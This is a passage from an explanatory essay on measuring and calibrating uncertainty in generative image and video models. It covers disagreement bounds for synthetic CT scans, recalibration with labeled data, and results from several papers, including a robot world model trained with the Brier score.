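For the CT scans, variation implies error because there is only one right answer. If two synthetic scans disagree about whether a point lies inside the lumen, at least one of them is wrong. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that disagree about that point and $e$ the share of scans that are wrong about it. Each disagreeing pair contains at least one wrong scan, and the chance that a pair contains one is at most $2e$, so

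$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

If 40 percent of pairs disagree, at least 20 percent of the scans are wrong about that point. No such bound holds for the art videos, because all four can differ and still be good. Someone looking for ideas may prefer a generator that offers four different interpretations to one that repeats itself.

The bound is zero when all the scans agree, but as with text answers, they may still share a mistake.

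Most prompts combine both situations. If the prompt asks for three red apples on a table, images with different numbers of apples can't all be correct, but they can be if only the table differs. A useful score would therefore count only differences in what the prompt specifies, just as text answers should be grouped according to the correctness rule. Comparing whole images, by pixels or with CLIP, mixes these differences with ones the prompt allows.

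### What it would take to get a probability

Recalibration could turn any of these scores into a probability, given labeled images from the same generator and a similar mix of prompts, with each label assigned under a stated rule. For PUNC, people would have to judge whether each image matches its prompt. For Jazbec and colleagues' score, they could judge whether each image is free of visible defects. The art videos would need viewers to judge whether each video is an acceptable reading of the description, and variation might not help predict those judgments.

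Ou and colleagues already have the right kind of labels. They could choose a standard, such as a Dice score of at least 0.85, and fit the uncertainty scores to the share of slices that meet it. But 20 patients are again too few for a precise fit.

For ordinary prompts, *Pinocchio* (2026) uses 3,750 images from five generators. People had checked the images for 27 kinds of failure. A predictor of correctness, trained on other tasks, ranked the images with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC rose to 0.95 when the researchers adapted the predictor to images from four of the generators and tested it on the fifth. Labels like these could support a calibration test, but the paper reports only ranking results for images.

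Papers sometimes call uncertainty scores calibrated when they have only tested how well the scores rank outputs. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) does this based only on a rank correlation, in which videos with lower uncertainty tended to match their prompts better according to CLIP.

The clearest example of actual probabilities comes from robotics. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a video of a robot arm from the opening frame and the arm's planned movements. The prediction can be checked against real footage of the same movements. A small added network estimates the probability that each small part of each predicted frame, in compressed form, lies within a chosen distance of the real footage. Mei and colleagues trained this network with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

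Its expected calibration error was 0.07 on a varied collection of robot recordings. A version trained on another collection had an error of 0.10 on 50 new recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting or arm attachments. These errors are low, but always quoting the average accuracy for the chosen distance would also give good calibration. Confidence was less useful for ranking outputs by the size of their error, with a correlation of only −0.15 between the two on the varied collection.

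Mei and colleagues also generated several videos for the same movements and used their variance as a score. The variance tracked the error slightly more closely than their own method did in that comparison, with a correlation of 0.42 against −0.36 (their method measures confidence, so its correlation should be negative). They didn't compute a calibration error for the variance because it isn't a probability. Fitting it to the same footage would have turned it into one, and it might then have worked about as well as their method.

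A generated picture has no original to compare it with, so Lao Beyer and Karaman test the model on real photographs. They add some noise to the photographs, have the model restore them, and compare the predicted variance with the actual errors. This can show whether the predicted variance is the right size for restored photographs, but not how often a picture made from pure noise matches its prompt. People still have to look at the pictures to determine that.
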